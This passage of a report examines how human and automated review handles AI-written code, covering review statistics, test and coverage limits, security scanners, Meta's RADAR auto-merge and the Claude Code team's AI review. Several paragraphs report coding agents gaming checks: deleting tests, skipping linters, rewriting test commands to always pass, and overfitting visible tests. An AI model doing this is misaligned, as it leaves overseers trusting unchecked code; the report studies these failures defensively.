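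GitHub's approval rules follow the first reading, since they do not count the approval of the developer who assigned Copilot the task. This seems safer. If the developer who asked for the discount-code change has never heard of the marketing form, they will share the mistaken assumption about expiry dates in the agent's code, however carefully they read it, while a colleague might not.

Review rates also depend on when the data were collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human-written share of about 14%. The reviews in AIDev end in July 2025, so the 61% from Duma and colleagues may no longer hold. Projects that still skipped reviews did so selectively, leaving 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of their bug fixes.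 An agent's tests can repeat the mistake in its code, so skipping their review is riskier than it may look.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, report what seems to be the opposite trend. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in AIDev, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on particular lines dropped by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. The researchers favor the explanation that reviewers grow used to agents' code and inspect it less.

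The two trends are compatible because more changes can get a review while each review gets thinner. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged changes received any human review, while Yu and colleagues measured what experienced reviewers did during reviews. But the evidence for habituation is weaker than the title suggests. Better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but it doesn't show whether they became less careful with the agents' code or the agents improved.

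### Review inside companies

Public repositories reveal little about commercial software, where managers can set targets and assign reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had almost reached that goal and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

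Each reviewer's load also roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the rates of reverts and post-merge fixes stayed flat.

The flat revert rate matters because it is the closest these studies come to measuring harm. Lighter human review did not visibly let more faults through per change. Reviewers may have read the changes properly before approving them without comment, automated review may have caught what they missed, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. However, a flat rate on twice as many changes still means about twice as many reverts. The rate also would not reflect a duplicated function or a team's fading knowledge of its own code, because developers revert changes that break something noticeable.

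Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 survey responses at a large company. They do not name the company, but all of the researchers worked at Microsoft. In one group of 322 respondents, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The interviews suggest two reasons for the shift. Some developers said AI tools now fix small errors before a person looks at the code, which leaves time for larger questions. Others said there was too much code to read line by line. The 71% therefore includes both people whose reviewing has improved and people who have given up part of it.

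Other answers suggest that the second group is substantial. Among respondents who could compare now with the time before AI-assisted coding, 60% said they saw oversized changes more often and 13% less often. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common according to 47% and less common according to 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". However, 47% said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, while 20% said they had become more common. Respondents were evenly split on whether inadequately tested changes had become more or less common.

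Newman and colleagues tried four measures of how much AI review people used or encountered, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so the result does not show that the help is useless. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. If both sets of answers are right, the growth in code to review is taking up at least as much time as AI saves.

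All of these findings are self-reported. The researchers emailed 28,130 people, of whom 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the survey. Developers who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond, while the most overloaded may not have had time.

### What gives way when hours stay fixed

Some arithmetic shows why a heavier load must change reviewing even if everyone remains conscientious. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. Suppose that the reviewer at the online shop has eight hours and reads carefully at 200 lines an hour. That speed is an assumption, somewhat faster than Fagan's 150. If *n* changes arrive each week with *L* lines each, and the reviewer reads *r* lines an hour, then reading everything takes

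$$H = \frac{n \times L}{r}$$

hours. Twenty changes of 80 lines come to 1,600 lines, which exactly fill the eight hours. Now let the changes double in length, and then let their number double as well, as the load did at the company He and colleagues studied:

| Weekly load | Hours needed at 200 lines an hour | Share readable in 8 hours | Speed needed to read everything in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
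| 20 changes of 80 lines | 8 | 100% | 200 lines an hour |
| 20 changes of 160 lines | 16 | 50% | 400 lines an hour |
| 40 changes of 160 lines | 32 | 25% | 800 lines an hour |

In the second row, a reviewer who refuses to hurry can finish ten of the twenty changes each week. After a month, forty changes are waiting, which would take another month to review. Few teams would tolerate that backlog, so the reviewer speeds up, reads only part of each change, or approves some changes unread. Otherwise the team has to find eight more hours a week for review, give part of the reading to an AI reviewer, or accept fewer changes.

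Field studies have found most of these responses. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, possibly because their queues had grown. Newman and colleagues found that 57% of survey respondents asked about coping strategies had become more selective about which parts of a change they looked at, and 34% had set aside more time. The company that He and colleagues studied relied increasingly on automated review.

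The calculation is crude. A reviewer who started with spare time could absorb some of the growth. Lines also differ in how much attention they need. If half of the 3,200 lines in the second row were tests that the reviewer skimmed at 800 lines an hour, the total would fall from 16 hours to 10. But in the discount-code change, a careful reader of the tests could have noticed that none of them covered the discount code's last day. The formula also includes no time for searching the rest of the codebase, which was the only way to find the conflicting function.

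Reading speed may not stay constant either. Agarwal and colleagues also sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and built a theory from the causes and effects that practitioners described. In these accounts, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply and lowers their motivation, which makes them read less deeply still. Reviewers who skim then learn less about the codebase, so they are less prepared for the next review. If that is right, *r* for careful reading falls over time, and a team that skims to get through a busy quarter will find it harder to return to careful reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested these hypotheses, and a language model did the first round of coding the documents.

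### Who bears the cost

In the formula, authors determine the number and length of changes, while reviewers supply the hours. Coding agents greatly reduce the work of producing a change without reducing the work of checking it by as much. A company that measures success by merged pull requests per author, as the one in He and colleagues' study did, credits the author and doesn't count the extra reviewing.

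For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners about this problem, apparently the same ones who described the evidence they want before approving a change. Of these, 78% had seen an increase in pull requests awaiting review since AI-written changes became common. One respondent objected to an exchange that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The paper also cites a count by Zhong and colleagues, who found 11.8% more review rounds for AI-written code.

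Rahman and colleagues call the transferred work "reviewability debt". A pull request carries this debt when it looks finished but leaves the reviewer to work out its purpose, whether anyone has checked it, or who will maintain it. Even a correct change can carry a lot of it. If the discount-code change had been correct but had not explained how the shop defines an expiry date, the reviewer would still have had to investigate.

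Many reviewers say they now try to push work back to the submitter. Before starting on an AI-written pull request, 67% want the pipeline checks or tests to pass, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. If the description is vague, generic and AI-written, 65% are more likely to postpone or skip the review. Once the checks had passed, respondents were also less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% would accept a human-written version under these conditions, but only 20% would accept an AI-written one. Rahman and colleagues treat that gap as an upper limit, partly because of the question order described earlier.

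These demands don't match the quick, silent merges in the GitHub data. Part of the reason is probably that people review less carefully on a busy day than they intend to. Another possible reason is that the strictest reviewers work on projects that receive many changes from strangers, while many silent merges are developers accepting their own agents' work.

Newman and colleagues' respondents likewise favoured making authors do more. From the strategies that they had used or seen used, they picked the two most helpful:

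| Strategy | Used or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind the change | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |
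| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

The ranking favours common strategies because people could choose only those they had encountered. Training ranks low, but most people who had experienced it put it in their top two. A high rating also does not show that a strategy leads reviewers to find more faults.

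Still, the first two fit the calculation, because an author who catches an error before submission saves the reviewer a round of comments, and an explanation of intent saves time spent guessing. A size limit helps less than it seems to, because an author can split 160 lines into two changes of 80, and the reviewer still has to read all 160. Documentation might have prevented the discount-code fault if someone had written down that codes remain valid until the end of their last day and the agent had read it.

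Self-review helps only if the author studies the code. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described authors who could not explain why their change worked as it did. Among survey respondents, 49% saw this more often than before, while 26% saw it less often. Some authors passed the reviewer's comments to their agent and returned whatever it produced. One interviewee had tried to coach an agent through comments relayed by the author, but the agent still did not get the change right.

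Reviewers put less effort into a change when its author seems to have put in little. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort in Rahman and colleagues' survey, 57% said they put more into a review when the author had visibly worked on the change. When a change seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45% described a colder kind of review, in which they checked whether the code was safe to merge and did little teaching. Newman and colleagues similarly found that 62% of respondents felt their exchanges with authors were less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Junior developers, including those who understand the code they submit but have no easy way to show it, therefore lose some of the mentoring that review used to provide.

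## What automated pipeline checks establish

Many reviewers won't open an AI-written change until its pipeline checks pass, which saves them from reading code that doesn't build. Each check compares the change with something fixed in advance, such as a set of expected results or a database of known flaws. A pass means only that the check found no mismatch, so the change may still not work.

### What each check compares

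The examples in this table come from the online shop.

| Check | Input | Claim that a pass supports | Fault it catches | Fault it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and type check | Source code, libraries and declared types | The program builds, and its parts fit together wherever types are declared | Code that passes a customer's name where a function expects a date | A comparison of two dates that uses the wrong deadline |
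| Linter | Source text and a list of suspicious or untidy patterns | No enabled pattern matched | A variable that nothing uses | A second version of a function that already exists |
| Unit tests | Single functions, with chosen inputs and expected results | Those inputs gave those results | A checkout that refuses a code valid until next week | Any case that no test tries |
| Integration tests | Several parts running together, often with a test database | The tested journeys worked in the test environment | A checkout that cannot read the dates saved by the marketing form | A query that slows down under Christmas traffic |
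| Static security analysis | Source code and rules describing dangerous patterns | No enabled rule matched the code that the tool managed to analyse | User input placed directly in a database query | A missing check that an order belongs to the person viewing it |
| Dependency scan | The list of libraries and a database of known flaws | No listed version had an entry in the database that day | An old library with a published flaw | A flaw that nobody has reported yet |
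| Secret scan | The text of the change and patterns for keys and passwords | Nothing resembled a known kind of secret | A cloud access key pasted into a settings file | Code that writes customers' passwords to a log |

The faulty discount-code change could pass all of these checks. It handles expiry dates differently from how the shop intends, and a check can catch that only if someone has written a test for the intended behavior.

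Some of these results also expire or hold only under certain conditions. A library that passes the dependency scan on Monday may fail on Tuesday because someone disclosed a flaw overnight, even though the team hasn't changed the code. If a secret scan runs after a developer has pushed a change, any key it finds is already in the repository's history, so the team has to replace the key as well as delete the line.

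### What a passing test shows

A test runs the code on an input and compares the outcome with an expected result, both chosen by a person or a model. For example, if an agent writes two tests for a discount code, one for last week and one for next week, they try only two of the 31.5 million seconds in a year when a customer could use the code.

The test results don't establish that the checkout behaves correctly at other times. Anyone who concludes that it does is relying on their own reading of the implementation. That is often reasonable, since a simple date comparison should behave consistently on each side of the deadline, but in this example the conclusion is false for the whole of the code's last day.

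The expected result can also be wrong. A pass then shows that the code contains the same error as the test.

### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Suppose the reviewer notices that neither test comes close to the deadline and asks for one that does. The agent adds this:

```python
code = DiscountCode(expires_at=datetime(2026, 12, 31))

def test_refuses_code_at_midday_on_expiry_date():
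    assert checkout_refuses(code, at=datetime(2026, 12, 31, 12, 0))
```

The marketing form stores the date as midnight at the start of the day, so the checkout refuses the promotional code at midday, despite the shop's promise to customers. The test still passes because the agent misread the requirement and based both the implementation and the test on that misreading.

The reviewer is now worse off than before, because the test's name suggests that someone has thought about the last day, which makes the change look safer. The test will also fail if a developer later corrects the checkout, and an agent told to make the tests pass may then put the fault back.

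Someone who had read only the promise to customers would have written the opposite test, expecting the checkout to accept the code at midday, and it would have failed at once. A test's independence depends on where its expected result comes from. Using a different model helps less if that model works from the same vague request. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), a separate model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote tests from a description of each program's intended behaviour. This keeps the tests from copying the program's mistakes, but they can still copy a mistake in the description.

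*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the same pattern. An agent running the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote a test with 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and extended the test to 33 checks. The service passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four of their hidden security tests, because it read uploaded files in a way that let an attacker create program objects of their choosing. The specification had not mentioned security, and the agent's checks didn't cover it.

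*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part as when people worked alone. Tests added with an agent's involvement were also more likely to contain a statement that decides whether the test passes. The study did not measure whether the tests checked for the correct behavior.

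### What coverage figures add

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. For a single change, the useful version is diff coverage:

$$\text{diff coverage} = \frac{\text{changed lines that the tests ran}}{\text{changed lines that the tests could have run}}$$

The main part of the discount-code change has two such lines, and the tests run both, so its diff coverage is 100%. It would still be 100% if the tests ran those lines without checking the result. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as the step that should add a day to the expiry date.

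A low test coverage figure is more informative than a high one, because tests provide no evidence about a line they never run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) found many such lines in agents' work from the AIDev collection. About half of the pull requests that changed a program's code changed no tests. Among merged pull requests that the researchers could build and run, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 65% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

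Among pull requests that included test changes, the agents' tests raised diff coverage in only 36% of those in Java and 22.5% of those in Python. In some of the Java pull requests, coverage could not rise because existing tests already ran every changed line. Three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain added tests that ran code other than the lines the agent had changed. A reviewer who sees new test files and passing checks could easily assume that the changed lines were tested.

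Tests covered error handling least. They missed 81% of the lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 86% in Java's, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Error-handling code runs when, for example, a payment fails or a file is missing. Faults do the most harm in these situations, and demonstrations don't reveal them.

Some of the Python figures may reflect tests that did not run properly on the researchers' machines, and the agents in AIDev are older than current ones. The problem also isn't limited to agents. In the 95 repositories they could build, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between agent-supported and human-written pull requests in how well tests covered the changed code.

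### What mutation testing adds

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect changes to the code. A tool makes a small change, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. The mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught, excluding those that don't change how the program behaves.

The discount-code change now has three tests, for last week, next week and midday on the last day. A tool might make these four alterations:

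| Alteration | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| `<` becomes `>` | All three |
| The checkout never refuses a code | Last week, midday |
| The checkout always refuses a code | Next week |
| `<` becomes `<=` | None |

The mutation score is 75% (three out of four), although diff coverage is 100%. The surviving mutant behaves differently only at the exact moment stored as the expiry time, which no test checks. If the agent adds a test for that moment, the score rises to 100%, but the checkout still refuses valid codes for a whole day.

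Because mutation testing starts from the existing code, it can show that the tests detect changes to the code's behavior, but not that the behavior is what the shop wanted. The surviving mutant does, however, identify the behavior to ask about. A person who asks what should happen at the exact moment of expiry would need only one more question to find out how the marketing form stores dates, while an agent optimizing only for a higher score can write a test that records whatever the code does now. The method is also slow, since every mutant needs another run of the tests, so a team might apply it only to the changed lines.

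### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Public benchmarks for coding agents mostly use tests to decide whether an agent has succeeded. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR studied whether software maintainers would agree with the test results. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The patches addressed real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, and nearly all had passed its tests.

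Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for that, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

The reasons for rejection matter more than the total. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't check. Others had functional faults that the tests had missed: they failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. But it also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

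The models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rejection rate has probably fallen since. METR saw code quality improve between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared thirteen current models and found that more capable ones write more maintainable code. The benchmark is no longer a reliable way to check. Kadam reports that the leading system scored 97% on it by September 2026, and that OpenAI stopped using it in February because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training.

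A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, grades code using hidden tests and criteria that maintainers wrote, covering behaviour, damage to existing features, cleanliness and project conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which suggests that writing down what a good reviewer looks for takes a lot of work.

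Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model given explicit security requirements failed six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the test allowed. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with "pass1". An agent that keeps revising until the tests pass would have to remove the password rule.

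### What static security analysers miss

A clean security scan does not show that code is secure. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested three analysers. CodeQL turns a program into a database and searches it for dangerous patterns, Infer analyses each procedure and how procedures affect one another, and Semgrep mainly matches patterns in the source files. The researchers used 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the tool gave at least one relevant warning in the files the fix changed.

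| Analyser | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep, with 170 rules | 46.5% | 47.9% |

An analyser that recognised these vulnerabilities would flag many more vulnerable snapshots than fixed ones. Only the 2024 release of Infer did so, and it still missed about 90% of the vulnerabilities. The newest CodeQL flagged almost three times as many vulnerable snapshots as its 2021 release, but it also flagged more fixed ones.

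The true miss rates are probably higher than the table implies, because a warning counted as a detection even if it was about a different problem. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow both before and after developers fixed a vulnerability. The fix made the program reject an empty header and had nothing to do with the overflow.

The comparison makes analysers look worse than they would in everyday use, for two reasons. A fixed snapshot may contain other real defects, so some warnings on fixed code may be correct. Projects that already run an analyser will also have removed many of the vulnerabilities it can find, leaving studies like this with the ones that are harder to detect.

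A scan can also report success without having analyzed all the code. Semgrep reported success on every snapshot, but for 79% of them its output recorded that it had failed to parse some code or had timed out. A pipeline that checks only the final status would mark every snapshot as passed.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports a human check of 1,080 code samples written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each task targeted one kind of weakness, and 39% of the samples contained it. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep found 54%. When the tools reported a weakness, CodeQL was right 67% of the time and Semgrep 52%.

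Out of 100 samples, 39 were vulnerable. CodeQL caught about 13 of those and reported 80 samples as clean, so about 26 of the 80 were vulnerable. By these figures, a clean CodeQL report lowered the chance of the weakness from 39% to about 32%. The same calculation for Semgrep gives about 30%. A clean scan is some evidence that code is safe, but it is too weak to replace a reviewer's own search for security problems.

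Agents can revise code until an analyser's warnings disappear, but fewer warnings don't necessarily mean better code. When Kadam tried this with four models, the number of warnings fell, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

In the newest security results, a team that merged whatever passed functional tests would have merged vulnerable code most of the time. Wu and colleagues gave six agents, all running models from 2026, 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether each program worked and whether it withstood attacks while running. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks in only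 25.1% of tasks.

The researchers then ran four of the agents again with one added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two others gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. The functional results barely changed. Braz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told human reviewers to look for security issues, which took about as little effort.

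Results also varied by type of fault. The agents avoided memory errors in 34% of tasks, since careful code includes the necessary checks anyway. They almost never succeeded when security depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal. A reviewer who knows the business can supply that policy without the explicit rule an analyser would need.

The 25% comes from tasks where a developer had already introduced a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult ones, so it is not an estimate for everyday code. Studies of code in ordinary use find much lower rates. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* scanned 2,315 snippets that GPT models had written for developers, confirmed vulnerabilities in 48 files, or about 2%, and concluded that the code was about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' own. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a larger study by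 Schreiber and Tippe, in which 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools had at least one detectable weakness, with the highest rates in Python. The 2% is probably too low, because that study's researchers confirmed only what scanners had flagged. Checking the warnings by hand was also the slowest part of their work, and a team that makes a scanner block merges will have to do the same checking.

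Evidence is mixed on whether newer models write safer code. Kadam found that security improves with capability across the thirteen current models, although frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) reports that in the security company Veracode's tests of more than a hundred models over four years, generated code passed 56% of the time, and that this rate has hardly changed. Veracode sells security testing and its figure pools strong and weak models, so Kadam's comparison is the better guide for a team using a leading model. Neither finding supports merging code based on functional tests alone.

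### What checks do better than people

Despite these gaps, automated checks apply their rules more consistently than any reviewer can. A rule that recognises a particular kind of database injection works as well on the fortieth change of the day as on the first. Reviewers in the experiments described earlier often missed flaws that were in plain view, and a hurried reviewer will miss more. Tests also accumulate, because once a team has written a test for a fault, every later change has to pass it.

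An automated tool's results are consistent only within a particular version and configuration. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 114 CodeQL versions in which the tool stopped detecting 21 known vulnerabilities after an update. Some tests also pass or fail at random, and developers who get used to rerunning them may ignore a real failure.

The advantage holds only if the author of the change cannot alter the check. Test files and pipeline settings usually sit in the same repository as the program, so an agent can make a failing test pass by either repairing the code or weakening the test. GitHub warns that some agents remove tests, skip the linter or rewrite a test command so that it always reports success.

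An agent can also pass a test without editing it, by writing code that handles the tested cases and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then running hidden tests of the same specification. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the largest gaps grew with the size of the program. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but it also includes ordinary failures, where an agent built each feature properly but failed to make the features work together. In either case, a team that relies on the visible tests can accept code that doesn't meet the specification.

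### Separate approval for changes to the checks

The main defence is to require separate approval for any edit to a test or a pipeline setting, because such an edit changes the safeguard itself. On GitHub, a team can name an owner for the test folders and the files that define the pipeline, and use branch protection to require that owner's approval. This works only if the agent's account cannot give the approval or change the rule.

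GitHub advises reviewers to look at these files before reading any of the program. It lists four warning signs: a lower coverage threshold, removed, renamed or skipped tests, a workflow that no longer runs on pull requests, and new conditions on when a step runs. Any of them should stop the merge until the author justifies the change.

Requiring separate approval for every test change would add a lot of work, since about half of the agents' code changes in Dipongkor and colleagues' data came with test changes. Most of the risk comes from edits to existing tests and deletions, so a team could require separate approval only for those and leave new tests to ordinary review. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests modified and deleted tests less often than human-written ones, which suggests that the extra approvals would be manageable. The finding is also mild evidence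 against the idea that agents routinely delete tests to get their work merged, although the study covered only merged changes and did not examine why anyone edited a test.

If editing a test means waiting for another approval, the rule gives people and agents one more reason to leave stale tests alone. When a requirement changes, old tests have to change too, and Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour. A team can reduce this problem by running the previous version of the tests against the new code. Each failure then marks a behaviour that the old tests specified and the new code changed, and the owner only has to decide whether the change was intended.

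New tests also need checking. Wu and colleagues accepted a security test for their benchmark only if it failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the fixed code. They had found that some existing tests searched the source text instead of running the program, so an agent could pass them by adding the right comment. GitHub also recommends requiring a test that fails on the old version of the program. This check catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. It would not have caught the discount-code tests, because the old checkout accepted every expired code, so the agent's tests failed on it as required.

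## AI reviewers and changes merged without a human reader

Some organisations now merge changes they consider safe without a human reader, so that reviewers can spend their time on the rest. The safeguard depends on how accurately they identify the safe changes. Anthropic's Claude Code team and Meta have both published accounts of how they do this.

### How Meta sorts its changes

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code in each change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Some large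 groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

An AI-written change goes through these steps:

1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from an agent that follows runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for one routine job, such as deleting code that nothing uses. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit.
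2. Fixed rules exclude some changes regardless of their quality. RADAR won't merge changes to open-source code, to code covered by the US financial-reporting law known as SOX, or to code that needs additional reviews.
3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. For runbooks on an approved list, the safest 50% of changes qualify. For most other AI sources, only the safest 20% do.
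4. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into safe and risky types. Removing dead code, adding tests and adding log messages count as safe, while a suspected bug or a security flaw counts as risky. To pass, a change must contain only safe edits, and the AI reviewer must give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. RADAR runs a final set of deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same change, unlike a language model.
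6. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If it fails any of the earlier steps, it goes to a human reviewer instead.

If a fixed script makes the same edit across many files without using a language model, Meta can approve the script once and skip the AI review of each change. For changes that people submit, the default risk limit is much stricter, allowing only the safest 5%. If such a change passes, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to drop the later review too.

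Steps 1 and 2 are easy to audit because they rely on records and file locations. Step 4 relies on a model's judgement, including its rating of its own confidence. That rating is useful only if changes rated 8 turn out to be safer than changes rated 6. If the online shop put its discount-code change through the same AI reviewer, the reviewer should refer it to a person because it alters a business rule. But Meta's list of safe edits includes extra defensive checks, and the reviewer could misclassify a line that refuses expired codes as one of them.

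### What RADAR's low incident rate shows

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its revert rate was one third that of other changes, and its production incident rate was one fiftieth. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents no matter who reviews them, so these figures don't show that AI review is safer than human review.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Take 1,000 changes, ten of which cause an incident. The riskiest 100 contain six of the ten, and the other 900 contain four. Per change, the riskiest tenth is therefore

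$$\frac{6/100}{4/900} = 13.5$$

times as likely to cause an incident as the rest. This would be true even if every change got exactly the same review.

The comparison in Meta's results is less extreme, because plenty of safe changes also go to people. If RADAR took 500 of the safer 900 at random, they would contain about 2.2 of the ten incidents, and the 500 left for people would contain 7.8. The changes that people reviewed would then look 3.5 times as dangerous just because of the sorting. That is far less than 50 times, but RADAR takes the safest changes rather than a random selection of the safer ones. They are mostly routine and come from sources with a clean record. Selection could explain most or all of the difference, and it can't be separated from any effect of the AI review using the published rates.

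Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Meta could answer the question by taking changes that pass every step, sending a random half to human reviewers, and comparing what happens to the two halves. Incidents are rare in this group, so the test would need a very large number of changes, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

The rates also depend on which changes Meta counts. Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of them, and a change that never merged can't be reverted. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, its rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. If the rates for other changes counted only merged ones, RADAR's rates would still be low in comparison, with a revert rate just over half as high instead of a third,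 and an incident rate about 1/31 as high instead of 1/50.

At one point Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, but they report only one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes. An increase after Meta relaxed the limit might not be visible in those averages.

A footnote gives more direct evidence in RADAR's favour. Experts examined every incident, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it probably means that the experts thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, Meta knows of no incident caused by skipping human review. But the experts judged this in hindsight, knowing that no human reviewer had been involved.

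### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. This is a lower standard than GitHub's approval rules, which don't let authors approve their own work.

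Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the conversation in which Claude wrote the code. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and only findings that pass the vote reach the author. A separate AI review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge, as do failed pipeline checks.

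An agent often also deals with the findings. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) describes authors returning to a pull request to find that an agent has already fixed the problems a reviewer found. This cycle of reviews and fixes can go on too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

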